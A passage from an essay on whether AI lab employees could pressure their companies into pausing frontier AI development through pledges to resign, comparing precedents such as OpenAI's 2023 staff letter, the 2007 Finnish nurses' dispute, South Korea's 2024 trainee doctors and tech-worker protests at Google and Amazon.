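Earlier pledges give some evidence of whether people who sign a pledge would go through with it, which the pledge's design can't show. In several of them, though, nobody had to act. The closest case happened at OpenAI, one of the same labs. In November 2023 nearly all of its staff threatened to leave together, and the company gave in within two days.

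### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". It also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board, and he quit that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, but on Sunday the board replaced her with an outsider, Emmett Shear. Just before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and its lawyers had drawn up papers for a new company by Saturday, according to court documents described in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

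The staff sent their letter on Monday. It had nearly 500 signatures when Neowin published it in *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. By the end of the day, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati's name came first. The letter set no minimum number of signatures for the pledge to take effect. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, although he was one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. According to Fortune (2026), he testified that year that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and had later backtracked and signed the letter.

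Late on Tuesday the company reinstated Altman, and several directors resigned. Fortune (2024) reported that a law firm hired by the new board found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, but that his conduct did not require his removal.

The promise was loosely worded. The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign from OpenAI and join the newly announced Microsoft subsidiary", in the text quoted by InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. Two sentences later they were firmer: "We will take this step imminently unless all current board members resign" (Fortune (2023)). The first statement didn't commit anyone to resigning, and the second sounds like a promise but gives no date. If the board had held out until Friday, a signer who hadn't yet resigned could have truthfully said that she had broken no promise.

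Many of the 747 OpenAI employees who signed the letter threatening to move to Microsoft probably didn't want to go. Business Insider spoke to current and former employees in December 2023. According to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), they thought Microsoft was slow and bureaucratic, and they stood to lose money by moving there. One former employee called the move a bluff, and others said they had felt pressure to sign, according to Wccftech's summary of the same report. Only a few people were interviewed, and they spoke after Altman had returned, so their accounts don't show what all the signatories would have done. But the accounts fit the incentives, since nearly everyone was better off if Altman came back and nobody had to move.

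The directors couldn't be sure that the threat was a bluff. Helen Toner, one of the four, testified that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility" of the threat. Murati had expected the letter to fail, and texted Altman that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). Early on Monday she told a Microsoft executive that the board was close to resigning and mentioned that Sutskever had signed. The letter may therefore have worked partly by winning over Sutskever, one of the directors it was aimed at.

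### What a demand to pause would lack

Microsoft's offer removed most of the risk of signing. The letter said that Microsoft had promised a position to every OpenAI employee, and *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported that Salesforce was courting them as well. Signers risked ending up at a company they liked less, but not unemployment. Nadella had his own reasons for the offer, testifying that he hadn't wanted the staff to start a separate company or to "get picked off by these recruiters".

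A rival could make the same offer to researchers who walked out over a pause, but it would want them to build models, which they would have promised to stop doing. If they accepted, their old employer would suffer and AI development would continue elsewhere. A charity could pay them to do safety work or nothing at all, but three months' pay for 100 researchers who earn $1 million a year would cost $25 million.

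OpenAI's employees were also about to sell some of their shares. Investors led by Thrive Capital had offered to buy them at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the sale was due to close in early December. Fortune (2023) called the sale "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. In *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, Clark, Holmes and Victor reported that three former employees who had planned to sell said they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price if it did. The sale was back on track as soon as Altman was reinstated, according to Heeter and Clark in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. Signing the letter was therefore a way for employees to protect their money, which signing a pause pledge would put at risk.

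With 97% of the staff on one side, the board had almost nobody left to run the company. The number of signers also rose by about 250 in a day, so most of the later signers were joining a visible majority. A secret pledge couldn't build momentum this way. It would spare people the pressure that some OpenAI employees felt, but that pressure probably added signatures. "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for far less, attracted signatures from about 4% of the staff of three labs. A hundred signers at a lab with thousands of employees would have to be hard to replace to win, because the company would still have nearly everyone else.

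The demand that the directors resign and reinstate Altman was also easy to meet. They could do it in an evening, everyone could see that they had done it, and they could not reverse it after leaving. But managers who agree to a pause stay in charge, so they can go back on it.

The investors wanted the same outcome as the staff. Fortune (2023) reported that some were considering legal action against the board, and South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Microsoft had signalled it wouldn't oppose Altman's return. By contrast, most investors in a frontier lab would oppose a long pause, even if some executives would accept one that also bound their rivals.

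Management's support mattered at least as much in 2023. The employees were backing their bosses against the board, and Altman and Murati discussed by text when to send the board the employees' letter. Signers didn't need the secrecy that a pause pledge requires, because their managers had probably signed too.

The fear of losing researchers does carry over. Toner testified that the threat gave Altman leverage to demand his job back "to avoid the company falling apart", and Nadella also feared a mass departure. A lab would have the same fear if the people threatening to leave wanted a pause, provided they were the people it needed most.

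The episode is an awkward precedent for using the tactic to promote safety, because a threat of mass resignation helps whatever cause most of the staff support, and in 2023 that was getting Altman back. The directors had dismissed him because they thought he was dishonest and resisted their oversight, and their complaints included how he had described the company's safety processes. The staff's threat drove most of those directors out. Nadella, who vetted their successors, testified that he had proposed mostly business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety".

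### Finland's nurses in 2007

Tehy, a Finnish health workers' union with 124,000 members, made a much firmer threat in October 2007. It announced that 12,800 members would resign together in five weeks unless they got a large pay rise, and that another 2,000 were ready to follow if the union asked, according to Reuters' *Finnish nurses threaten mass resignations over pay* (2007). Reuters gave the resignation date as 19 November, but the union and the government gave 20 November. BBC News' *Finnish nurses may quit en masse* reported that Tehy wanted 24% over 28 months and that the employers had offered 12%.

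In October the union gave the employers notice of the nurses' resignations, so each nurse would be out of her job on the agreed day unless something stopped it. The signers of the OpenAI letter said only that they might resign, so each would still have had to decide to do it. Organisers of a pause pledge could copy the nurses by collecting signed resignation letters in advance, for the trustees to deliver when the pledge takes effect. This would reduce last-minute dropouts, but probably also the number of people willing to sign.

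Only about a tenth of the members of Tehy, a Finnish nurses' union, joined the planned resignations, but they worked in public hospitals that could not function without them. In a telephone poll of about 1,000 Finns, 61% approved of the plan and a quarter disapproved, according to Jokivuori (2007), *Nurses' union rejects pay offer*.

Flak (2007) reported that mediators failed to reach a deal on 8 November and that further talks broke down a week later. The government then pushed an emergency law through parliament. The Patient Safety Act, adopted on 16 November, let provincial authorities order health workers to keep working where a staff shortage seriously endangered patients. Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health explained in *The Government wants to ensure patient safety in all conditions* that the orders could apply to people "irrespective of whether they have given notice".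 On the eve of the deadline, The Irish Times predicted in *Finnish nurses threaten all-out strike* that some of the nurses who had resigned would turn up for work because the law forced them to.

The dispute ended before anyone could see how well the law worked. A mediation board reached a pay deal late on Sunday 18 November, and the union's executive approved it unanimously the next day, according to a report from Tehy published by EPSU, a European federation of public service unions. Hospital Healthcare Europe's *Wage deal to stop mass nurse resignation in Finland* (2007) reported that the employers also accepted the deal and the union cancelled the resignations.

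The timing makes it hard to say why the two sides settled. The employers still made a deal two days after the law passed, which suggests that they didn't trust it to keep the hospitals open. But the law also gave the nurses a reason to settle, because those who refused a deal might have formally lost their jobs and still had to work. Both sides probably preferred a compromise to reaching the deadline without a deal.

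The prime minister, Matti Vanhanen, attacked the opposition for tolerating a threat to patients' lives and said that the next government's programme had to rule out a repeat, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working life. The law was temporary, but during another nurses' dispute in 2022 the government pressed on with a new patient safety act to restrict strikes, as STTK, a Finnish trade union confederation, complained in *The new controversial Patient Security Act limits the right to strike* (2022). A court meanwhile delayed strikes in intensive care units, with fines of €1 million per strike for each of two unions.

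Researchers who stop training models don't leave patients untreated, as doctors who stop work might, so a government would need a different reason to order them back. A government that saw its AI industry as vital to national security might consider that reason enough.

### South Korea's trainee doctors in 2024

South Korea's trainee doctors are the only group in these disputes that resigned in large numbers and stayed out. In February 2024 the government was planning to increase the number of medical school places each year by 2,000, from about 3,000, starting in 2025. Doctors said this would lead to unnecessary treatment and damage the national health insurance system's finances. Taipei Times (2024) reported that trainees at the country's five biggest hospitals had decided to resign together on Tuesday 20 February.

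About 1,600 trainee doctors stayed away from work on Tuesday and 7,813 on Wednesday, according to Fortune (2024). By Wednesday night, 9,275 of South Korea's roughly 13,000 trainees had handed in their resignations, though the hospitals had not accepted them (Asia News Network, *Number of South Korean junior doctors resigning nears 10,000*, 2024). The health ministry still ordered 6,038 of the doctors back to work. During a dispute in 2020, it had said that handing in a resignation didn't exempt a doctor from such orders (Seo, *'Resignation Letter and Work Commencement Order' Government Increases Pressure*).

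The government gave the trainees until the end of February to return and threatened them with prosecution or the loss of their medical licences. Only about 4% of those who had walked out went back. The government then prepared to suspend 7,000 licences, and police raided the offices of the Korean Medical Association, according to JURIST's *South Korea to suspend medical licenses of 7,000 trainee doctors* (2024). By mid-March more than 90% of trainees were off work. In July, with only 8% of trainees at work, the government dropped the suspensions because it was short of doctors, according to JURIST's *South Korea will not suspend licences for striking trainee doctors* (2024).

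The government could have punished a few hundred doctors, but suspending 7,000 would have made the shortage worse. Numbers protect employees who walk out together in the same way, whatever the law says. A lab could dismiss ten researchers as a warning to the rest, but it would find it much harder to dismiss the 300 who know how to train its next model.

The trainees took much longer to get what they wanted. The government returned the 2026 intake to its old level in 2025, more than a year after the walkout. By then the Constitutional Court had removed Yoon Suk Yeol, the president behind the plan, for declaring martial law, so the walkout alone doesn't explain the reversal. The trainees also lacked the public sympathy that the Finnish nurses had. A Gallup Korea poll found 76% of South Koreans in favour of training more doctors, according to DW. AI researchers asking for a pause might have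 more public support, but few AI companies would wait a year for their staff to return.

The doctors also had a strong personal reason to keep going. They described working more than 80 hours a week at about the minimum wage, and a larger supply of doctors would probably have reduced their later earnings. Their example shows that professionals can hold out against the state for months when they are protecting their own future, but most AI researchers would lose money from a pause.

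### Refusing work on principle

In 1985, American physicists organised a large refusal of funding from President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, partly in space. Its managers were recruiting university scientists. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois drafted pledges "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the text kept by the American Physical Society. Each signer's refusal took effect immediately, with no minimum number of signatures required.

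By October the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and a majority of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them, according to The Harvard Crimson (1985). A year after the drive began, it had 6,500 signatures, 3,700 from faculty and 2,800 from graduate students. The signers included 57% of the faculty at the top 20 physics departments, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. The total later reached almost 7,000, according to *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* by John Kogut, who had helped start the Illinois pledge.

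Petitions attract people who already agree, so the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of SDI, paid for a survey of 549 physicists picked at random from the APS directory. Physics Today (1986) reported that they opposed SDI by almost two to one. The organisers could therefore say with some confidence that the pledge reflected the views of their profession. The survey that the May 2026 proposal recommends could provide similar evidence about AI researchers.

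The boycott did not stop the research. The SDI office had already received about 3,000 inquiries from academics, and a Cornell vice-president saw no real threat to colleagues who wanted to take the money, according to Physics Today. Many signers also gave up little, since they had never planned to apply for SDI funds. The pledge's stated purpose was to deny the programme scientific respectability and so persuade Congress, and critics of the programme hoped for slower funding. The pledge was more useful for that than for causing a labour shortage. The physicists' experience is discouraging for AI researchers, who would be stopping work to slow the research itself, because others will still do the work even if a majority of the most eminent people in a field refuse.

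Jack Ruina shared the signers' worries about the programme but opposed the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he urged caution about restraining university research and pressuring colleagues. AI researchers who don't sign a pledge could make the same complaint if their colleagues hold it against them, particularly once the names are public.

In December 2016, after Donald Trump's first election, technology workers published the "Never Again" pledge. Signatories refused to build a register listing people by religion or help with mass deportations, and promised to resign rather than take part. Leigh Honeywell, then a security manager at Slack, drafted it with several others, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation. The pledge had about 60 signatures when it came out and more than 500 the next day, as Mic's *Tech workers vow not to build Muslim registry* reported.

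Each signer's promise depended on what her employer asked her to do, not on how many colleagues had signed. Trump's first administration never built the religious register, so the situation that would most clearly have required signers to refuse didn't arise. Deportation was harder to judge, because the pledge named nobody to decide whether, say, selling ordinary software to the immigration authorities counted as helping. Two signers at the same company could reach opposite conclusions and both believe they had kept their word. A pause pledge without an outside judge would have the same problem.

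Google's staff came closer to planning a stoppage in 2018, the year they also protested against the Pentagon's Project Maven and walked out over sexual harassment. The company was developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and executives had reportedly hidden parts of the project from Google's security and privacy reviewers. On 29 November, Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, said that if her colleagues raised $100,000 for a fund to support staff who might strike or resign, she would give the same amount. They pledged it within hours. According to The Register (2018), she said a strike would be justified if managers pressed the reviewers to approve Dragonfly against their judgment. Google replied that its privacy reviews were "non-negotiable".

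Within a day, 21 current and two former employees had pledged $125,000, or about $5,400 each, according to *Google employees pledge $200K to engineers to go on strike* (2018). A few days later, the fund had reached about $250,000. Fong-Jones wanted the fund to protect colleagues on H-1B visas in particular, and she asked an outside group, the Tech Workers Coalition, to set up a non-profit to hold the money, as Boing Boing (2018) reported. She acknowledged in *Google employees are so angry about how Google handled plans* (2018) that the pledges weren't binding.

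The donors promised only money, so their promises didn't show how many engineers would have stopped work. But the fund did address a weakness of pledges, which is that people lose their salaries when a pledge succeeds. Tabarrok's bonus doesn't cover that loss because it pays people when a pledge fails. At $5,000 a month each, $250,000 would have supported 50 strikers for a month. A fund for AI researchers, who earn far more, would have to be much larger or be limited to visa holders and others who couldn't manage without it.

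Google employees did not strike over Dragonfly. Google told the US Senate in 2019 that it had ended the project, but politicians, human rights groups and many of its staff had also criticised it, so the fund probably made a small difference at most. Fong-Jones had said she would quit on 1 February unless the company changed course, giving up about half a million dollars in stock, according to *Momentum for Google employee strike builds* (2018). She left early in 2019.

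The biologists who inspired the May 2026 proposal were trying to prevent mirror life, which nobody has yet made. A mirror bacterium's proteins and DNA would be mirror images of those in existing life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that it could spread unchecked. They said nobody should create one without strong evidence that it would be safe, and they asked funders not to pay for attempts. Some of them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards mirror cells and stopped.

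The biologists stopped without waiting for a threshold, but they had advantages that AI researchers lack. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, no company was earning money from one, and few laboratories could have attempted it. The people who understood the work best could talk to most of the others who might do it. Adamala could give up one line of research and keep running her laboratory, whereas a pretraining researcher at a frontier lab would be giving up her main job. The mirror life halt is good evidence that scientists will drop a dangerous project early, but much weaker evidence about whether they will stop when the work is making money and a rival is two months behind.

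### How much these cases can show

| Case | Condition for acting | People | Did they act? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff, 2023 | The board refuses to resign and reinstate Altman | 747 of 770 by the end of the first day | No | Altman returned within two days of the letter |
| Finnish nurses, 2007 | No pay deal by a set date in November | About 12,800 | No | Emergency law, then a pay deal |
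| South Korean trainee doctors, 2024 | The government keeps its plan for more medical students | 9,275 resignations in the first days | Yes | Licence suspensions dropped after five months; increase reversed for 2026 |
| SDI boycott, 1985–86 | None | 6,500 after a year | Yes, from signing | The programme continued |
| "Never Again", 2016 | The employer asks the signer to take part | More than 500 by the second day | The register never came | No register; deportation work left to each signer's judgment |
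| Dragonfly fund, 2018 | Managers override the privacy and security reviewers | 23 donors in the first days, plus the organiser | No strike | Google ended the project, mostly for other reasons |
| Mirror life, 2024 | None | 38 authors | Yes, those doing the work stopped | No known attempt to make a mirror bacterium |

None of these groups used the design in the May 2026 proposal. The OpenAI staff and the Finnish nurses threatened to quit if the other side refused their demands, and both got quick results. Most of their colleagues also supported the demands, which the other side could grant in one decision. Two cases are too few to show how much of the success came from the form of the threat and how much from the popularity of the demand.

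The list is also biased towards pledges that went well enough for somebody to report them. A group that collected eleven signatures and gave up would have left no trace. If there were 33 such failures, the two quick wins would be a success rate of 5% (2 of 40), not 29% (2 of 7). Nobody knows the real number of failures, so organisers can't use these cases to estimate their chances. People also tend to make threats when they already expect to win, and the OpenAI staff had good reason to expect that once Microsoft had offered them all jobs.

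OpenAI's reversal shows that a frontier lab can give in to its staff, and South Korea's doctors show that highly trained professionals don't always go back when the state threatens their careers. Neither group asked its employer to stop making its main product. The physicists and biologists did oppose the work itself, but they could refuse it and keep their jobs.

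## What protests by technology workers have achieved

In most protests at technology companies, employees have signed letters, walked out for an afternoon or sat in an executive's office without promising to quit. If such protests worked reliably, employees would not need to risk pledging to quit. Protesters won significant concessions at Google and Amazon in 2018 and 2019, but Google's staff have since lost two major disputes over government contracts.

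### Google and Amazon in 2018 and 2019

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage and help choose targets. When Google's staff learned in early 2018 that their company was working on it, about 4,000 signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". Roughly a dozen resigned. Employees also asked pointed questions at company meetings and set up an online group to plan further protests, according to the labour-law professor Andrias in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that broke international norms.

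Google's staff took their company out of Maven but did not stop the project. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the contract, and Maven later became the system through which the Pentagon used Anthropic's models for classified work, according to Obsolete. Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google removed the AI principles' pledge on weapons and surveillance from its website in February 2025. This was nearly seven years after Google made the pledge and 14 months before it signed the kind of contract the pledge might have prevented.

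The largest protest was on 1 November 2018, when about 20,000 Google employees, by the organisers' estimate, walked out in some 50 cities. A week earlier, the New York Times had reported that Google paid a senior executive $90 million when he left, although it had concluded that an allegation of sexual misconduct against him was credible. He denied the allegation. The organisers' demands included a public report on harassment, an employee representative on the board and an end to forced arbitration, which made employees take complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Pichai told staff beforehand that they would have the support they needed to take part. A week after the walkout, Google ended forced arbitration for sexual harassment claims, and in February 2019 it did the same for all disputes with employees. It never gave staff a seat on the board. Two of the organisers, Meredith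 Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, said managers had retaliated by cutting back their roles. Google denied this, and both women left in 2019.

At Amazon, well over 1,000 office workers announced that they would walk out on 20 September 2019 as part of a global climate strike. They wanted the company to reach zero emissions by 2030, stop selling cloud services that help oil companies find and extract oil, and stop funding politicians who deny climate change. On the day before the walkout, Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, promised that Amazon would reach net zero by 2040 and ordered 100,000 electric vans. Thousands of employees walked out anyway. Bezos refused to stop doing business with oil companies.

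Bezos made the climate promise before the walkout began, but the threat of a walkout probably affected the date of the announcement more than its contents, because a company can't plan an order for 100,000 vans within two weeks of its staff threatening a protest. The promise has also done less than the protesters hoped, since Amazon's emissions were higher in 2024 than in 2019 by its own figures. In 2020 the company dismissed two of the organisers, and it settled their complaint the following year. By late 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees had signed another open letter, which warned that the company's AI would do "staggering damage to democracy, our jobs, and the earth" (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*).

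The change to arbitration held up best. It cost Google little, employees would have noticed a reversal at once, and in 2022 Congress stopped all employers from forcing harassment claims into arbitration. No law required Google to keep its AI principles, so management could delete them when they became inconvenient. A lab could likewise abandon a pause that its staff had won, unless a government or an outside body could enforce it.

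### The dismissals of 2024

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Some employees objected from the start, and the war in Gaza brought them many more supporters. Hundreds of people protested outside Google's San Francisco offices in December 2023, according to In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*.

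On 16 April 2024 a much smaller group of employees occupied Google offices in New York and California, including the office of the head of the cloud division, and demanded that the company drop the contract. They stayed for hours until police arrested nine of them. Google kept the contract and dismissed 28 people the next day and about 20 more within a week. It said all of those dismissed had taken part in disruptive activity, while the organisers said some had only been nearby.

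Google could easily fire the protesters because there were so few of them. It had more than 180,000 employees and could lose 50 without delaying any of its work. The sit-ins also let the company talk about blocked offices and frightened colleagues instead of the contract. Employees who stay at home instead give their employer less to complain about, although they may still be breaking its rules.

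### The Pentagon letters of 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to allow any lawful military use of its models, but Anthropic refused to permit domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation it had previously used only for companies tied to hostile governments. The Pentagon was meanwhile seeking the same terms from Google and OpenAI, and employees of both companies responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They called on their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the two uses Anthropic had refused, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

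The letter gathered signatures quickly. Early on, The Decoder counted 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Kim (2026), in the Korean report *우리는 분열하지 않는다*, put the total at 957 on 4 March. By May, nearly 1,000 people at Google and more than 100 at OpenAI had signed, according to Obsolete. More than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote separately to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits. Employees of rival companies then filed a brief supporting Anthropic's case against the government, which Fortune (2026) called an unusual show of solidarity.

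The signers wanted the companies to hold out together, but OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon soon after Anthropic's talks collapsed. In response, staff objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said he would renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI then added a written ban on domestic surveillance, as Kim reported. The protesters didn't stop the deal, but they and the customers probably improved it.

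Google's employees tried again in April, while their own company was negotiating. More than 600 people from DeepMind and Google Cloud signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work, not just the two disputed uses, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Employees Sign Petition Urging CEO to Reject AI Deal* (2026). They argued that Google couldn't check what the military did with its models on a classified network, so a promise about particular uses would be worth little.

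Google signed the contract anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military. The contract allows any lawful use. It states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that Google would have to remove safeguards that interfered with a lawful government request. He thought OpenAI's published terms were stricter, although OpenAI had released only a small part of its contract. The Google letter eventually reached about 1,000 signatures, but by then Google had already signed the contract.

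Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior managers insisted Google wouldn't cave. He had lunch with Dean, the chief scientist, who had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and tried sending the chief executive a direct message. He also wrote a framework for such contracts, but nobody evaluated it. Even with unusually good access for an employee and a sympathetic chief scientist, Turner could not change the outcome.

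Turner later left, and so did others. A Google director resigned in June over the military contracts and said that management had lost its "moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Sofia Liguori followed in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) stresses that she left because of current military contracts, not speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. The BBC spoke to several other people who had recently resigned from DeepMind, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). These employees left one at a time, mostly months after Google had signed. They would have had far more leverage if they had told Pichai together in April that they would leave.

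### "Pacing the Frontier"

The July 2026 letter was about the same danger that concerns supporters of a pause pledge. Its signers wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that competition stopped any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier". The signers made no commitments themselves, so they could keep building stronger models without contradicting the letter.

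The total kept growing after the letter came out on 28 July, reaching 1,324 within days, by Willison's count. Andrew Trask's figures from the first evening, reprinted by thezvi, show how unevenly the support was spread:

| Company | Share of staff listed on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 |

DeepMind's true share was probably lower, because akrolsmir's copy of the list includes people from other parts of Google, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. That copy had 62 signers from Meta and none from xAI. The most senior people signed at a much higher rate than everyone else. Senior signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, several of Anthropic's founders and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg.

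Signers disagreed about slowing down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. A colleague known online as viemccoy also signed, but said he was "not in favor of stopping". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one later. If organisers of a pledge to quit tried to recruit from the list, many signers would turn them down.

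The broad wording also made it easy for employers to agree. OpenAI said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. Neither company had to change what it was doing. Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants AI development halted, complained that the text was "softpedaling" a danger that many experts think could destroy civilisation. thezvi agreed that it understated the danger but thought stronger wording would have lost signatures, which seems right. A petition asking the companies themselves to stop would have better tested how they treat staff who disagree with them.

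Governments acted on AI that summer, but the letter's influence is hard to see. In the two months before it appeared, the Trump administration had suspended two of Anthropic's models for several weeks under export controls and made OpenAI delay the full release of another model. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* reports that Trump had also signed an executive order on advanced AI in June with a 60-day deadline of 1 August. Officials therefore had work due that week regardless of the letter. On 7 August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a new process between the White House and the companies, with many of the details confidential. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development, which is much more than the signers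 had requested. The letter may have made it easier for politicians to take the subject seriously, but that kind of influence leaves little evidence.

### Why Google gave way over Maven and not later

Part of the answer is that far more people protested in 2018. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has also more than doubled its workforce since then, so the later protests look even smaller as a share of staff:

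| Protest at Google | People | Approximate share of Alphabet's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Maven letter, 2018 | About 4,000 signers | 5% |
| Harassment walkout, 2018 | About 20,000 | 21% |
| Sit-ins over Israel, 2024 | About 50 dismissed | 0.03% |
| Classified-work letter, 2026 | 600 signers, later about 1,000 | 0.3%, later 0.5% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the 2026 letter, whose signers came from two divisions. But even if all 600 had worked at DeepMind, they would have been only about 6% of its staff. Google gave up the Maven contract after about 5% of its employees had signed a protest letter, so a protest can succeed without anything like the near-unanimity of OpenAI's staff in 2023.

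The size of the contracts explains much less. Google told its staff that Maven was worth $9 million, while the Pentagon contracts that it and other AI companies won in 2025 were worth up to $200 million each. Both amounts are small for Alphabet, at about 0.007% and 0.05% of a year's revenue. Leaked emails also showed that Google's executives had expected Maven to grow to $250 million a year, so they knew in 2018 that they might be giving up a lot of later business.

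Refusing had become much riskier for companies, though. When Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms, the government ordered the military and all defence contractors to stop using its products within six months. Google risked nothing like that in 2018, when it could let a contract run out and wait for the news coverage to stop. Google could not leave Nimbus as easily, because that contract was already running and, according to Israeli officials at the signing, its terms would prevent the companies from withdrawing under boycott pressure.

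In 2026, Google's managers could also tell staff that refusing would put the company at a disadvantage without making the military any more careful, because OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. A lab that received a demand to pause would make the same argument about its rivals. "We Will Not Be Divided" was an attempt to answer this argument by organising at two companies at once, but neither group of employees said what it would do if its own company gave in.

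Managers had learned from Maven as well. A former employee who resigned over that project told Nolan that Google later shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. In 2026 the company never clearly told staff that it was negotiating with the Pentagon, and a DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues didn't know about the contract or the letter against it. The Maven campaign had months to grow in 2018 before Google decided whether to renew the contract, but employees learned of the 2026 deal only days before the company signed it.

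People who have studied this activism think its success depends heavily on the labour market. In 2020 Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge, reviewed six years of activism by AI workers and concluded that their successes had depended on a shared culture and on companies competing for scarce talent. Andrias cites more recent research suggesting that tech workers' professional culture helps them to act together. Many chose their careers because they thought technology could benefit society, and they feel betrayed when an employer uses it to do harm. But this feeling has rarely led to a lasting organisation. Only 1.3% of workers in America's professional and technical services belong to a union.

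The current and former employees who spoke to Nolan both thought that layoffs and automation had weakened staff since 2018. That is probably true of ordinary software engineers, but it doesn't explain well why Google ignored DeepMind's researchers, who were among the most sought-after employees in the world at the time. A threat to leave is more powerful when employees are hard to replace, but the April signers hadn't made one. In 2018, people were resigning while Google was still deciding what to do, and managers could reasonably wonder how many of the other signers would follow.

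OpenAI's experience in March suggests that public attention matters more than the number of signatures. About 100 of its employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", and the company apologised and changed its terms. Roughly ten times as many signed at Google, which then accepted weaker terms than OpenAI's. OpenAI had millions of customers who could quickly cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, and its deal was front-page news because it came straight after Anthropic's refusal. Google's deal came two months later, when public attention had faded. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, found it "disappointing" that the second deal attracted so much less debate.

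A pause pledge would make the threat to leave explicit, which the letters of 2026 did not, and a mass walkout from a frontier lab would certainly be news. But the threat that ended Google's part in Maven in 2018 made the company give up only a trivial part of its business. A company that stopped training frontier models would be giving up the product on which its valuation depends, so the threat would have to be much more serious.

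### The public walkout of October 2026

On Tuesday 20 October 2026 activists held a "National Walkout to Freeze AI" across the United States. It was a public campaign, not a stoppage by lab employees. The organiser was Irreplaceable, a non-profit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had founded in August. Its partners included a nurses' union, the Women's March and two groups focused on the dangers of AI, Evitable and Stop the AI Race. They wanted a pause on new AI development until the public had more say in how companies use the technology, a share of the economic benefits and stronger safety protections, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*.

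Rallies took place at about 50 sites in cities and on college campuses. News reports described individual events but gave no national turnout. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. If every site had drawn the same number, the total would have been around 1,200, about as many as signed "Pacing the Frontier", although some campus events may have been much larger.

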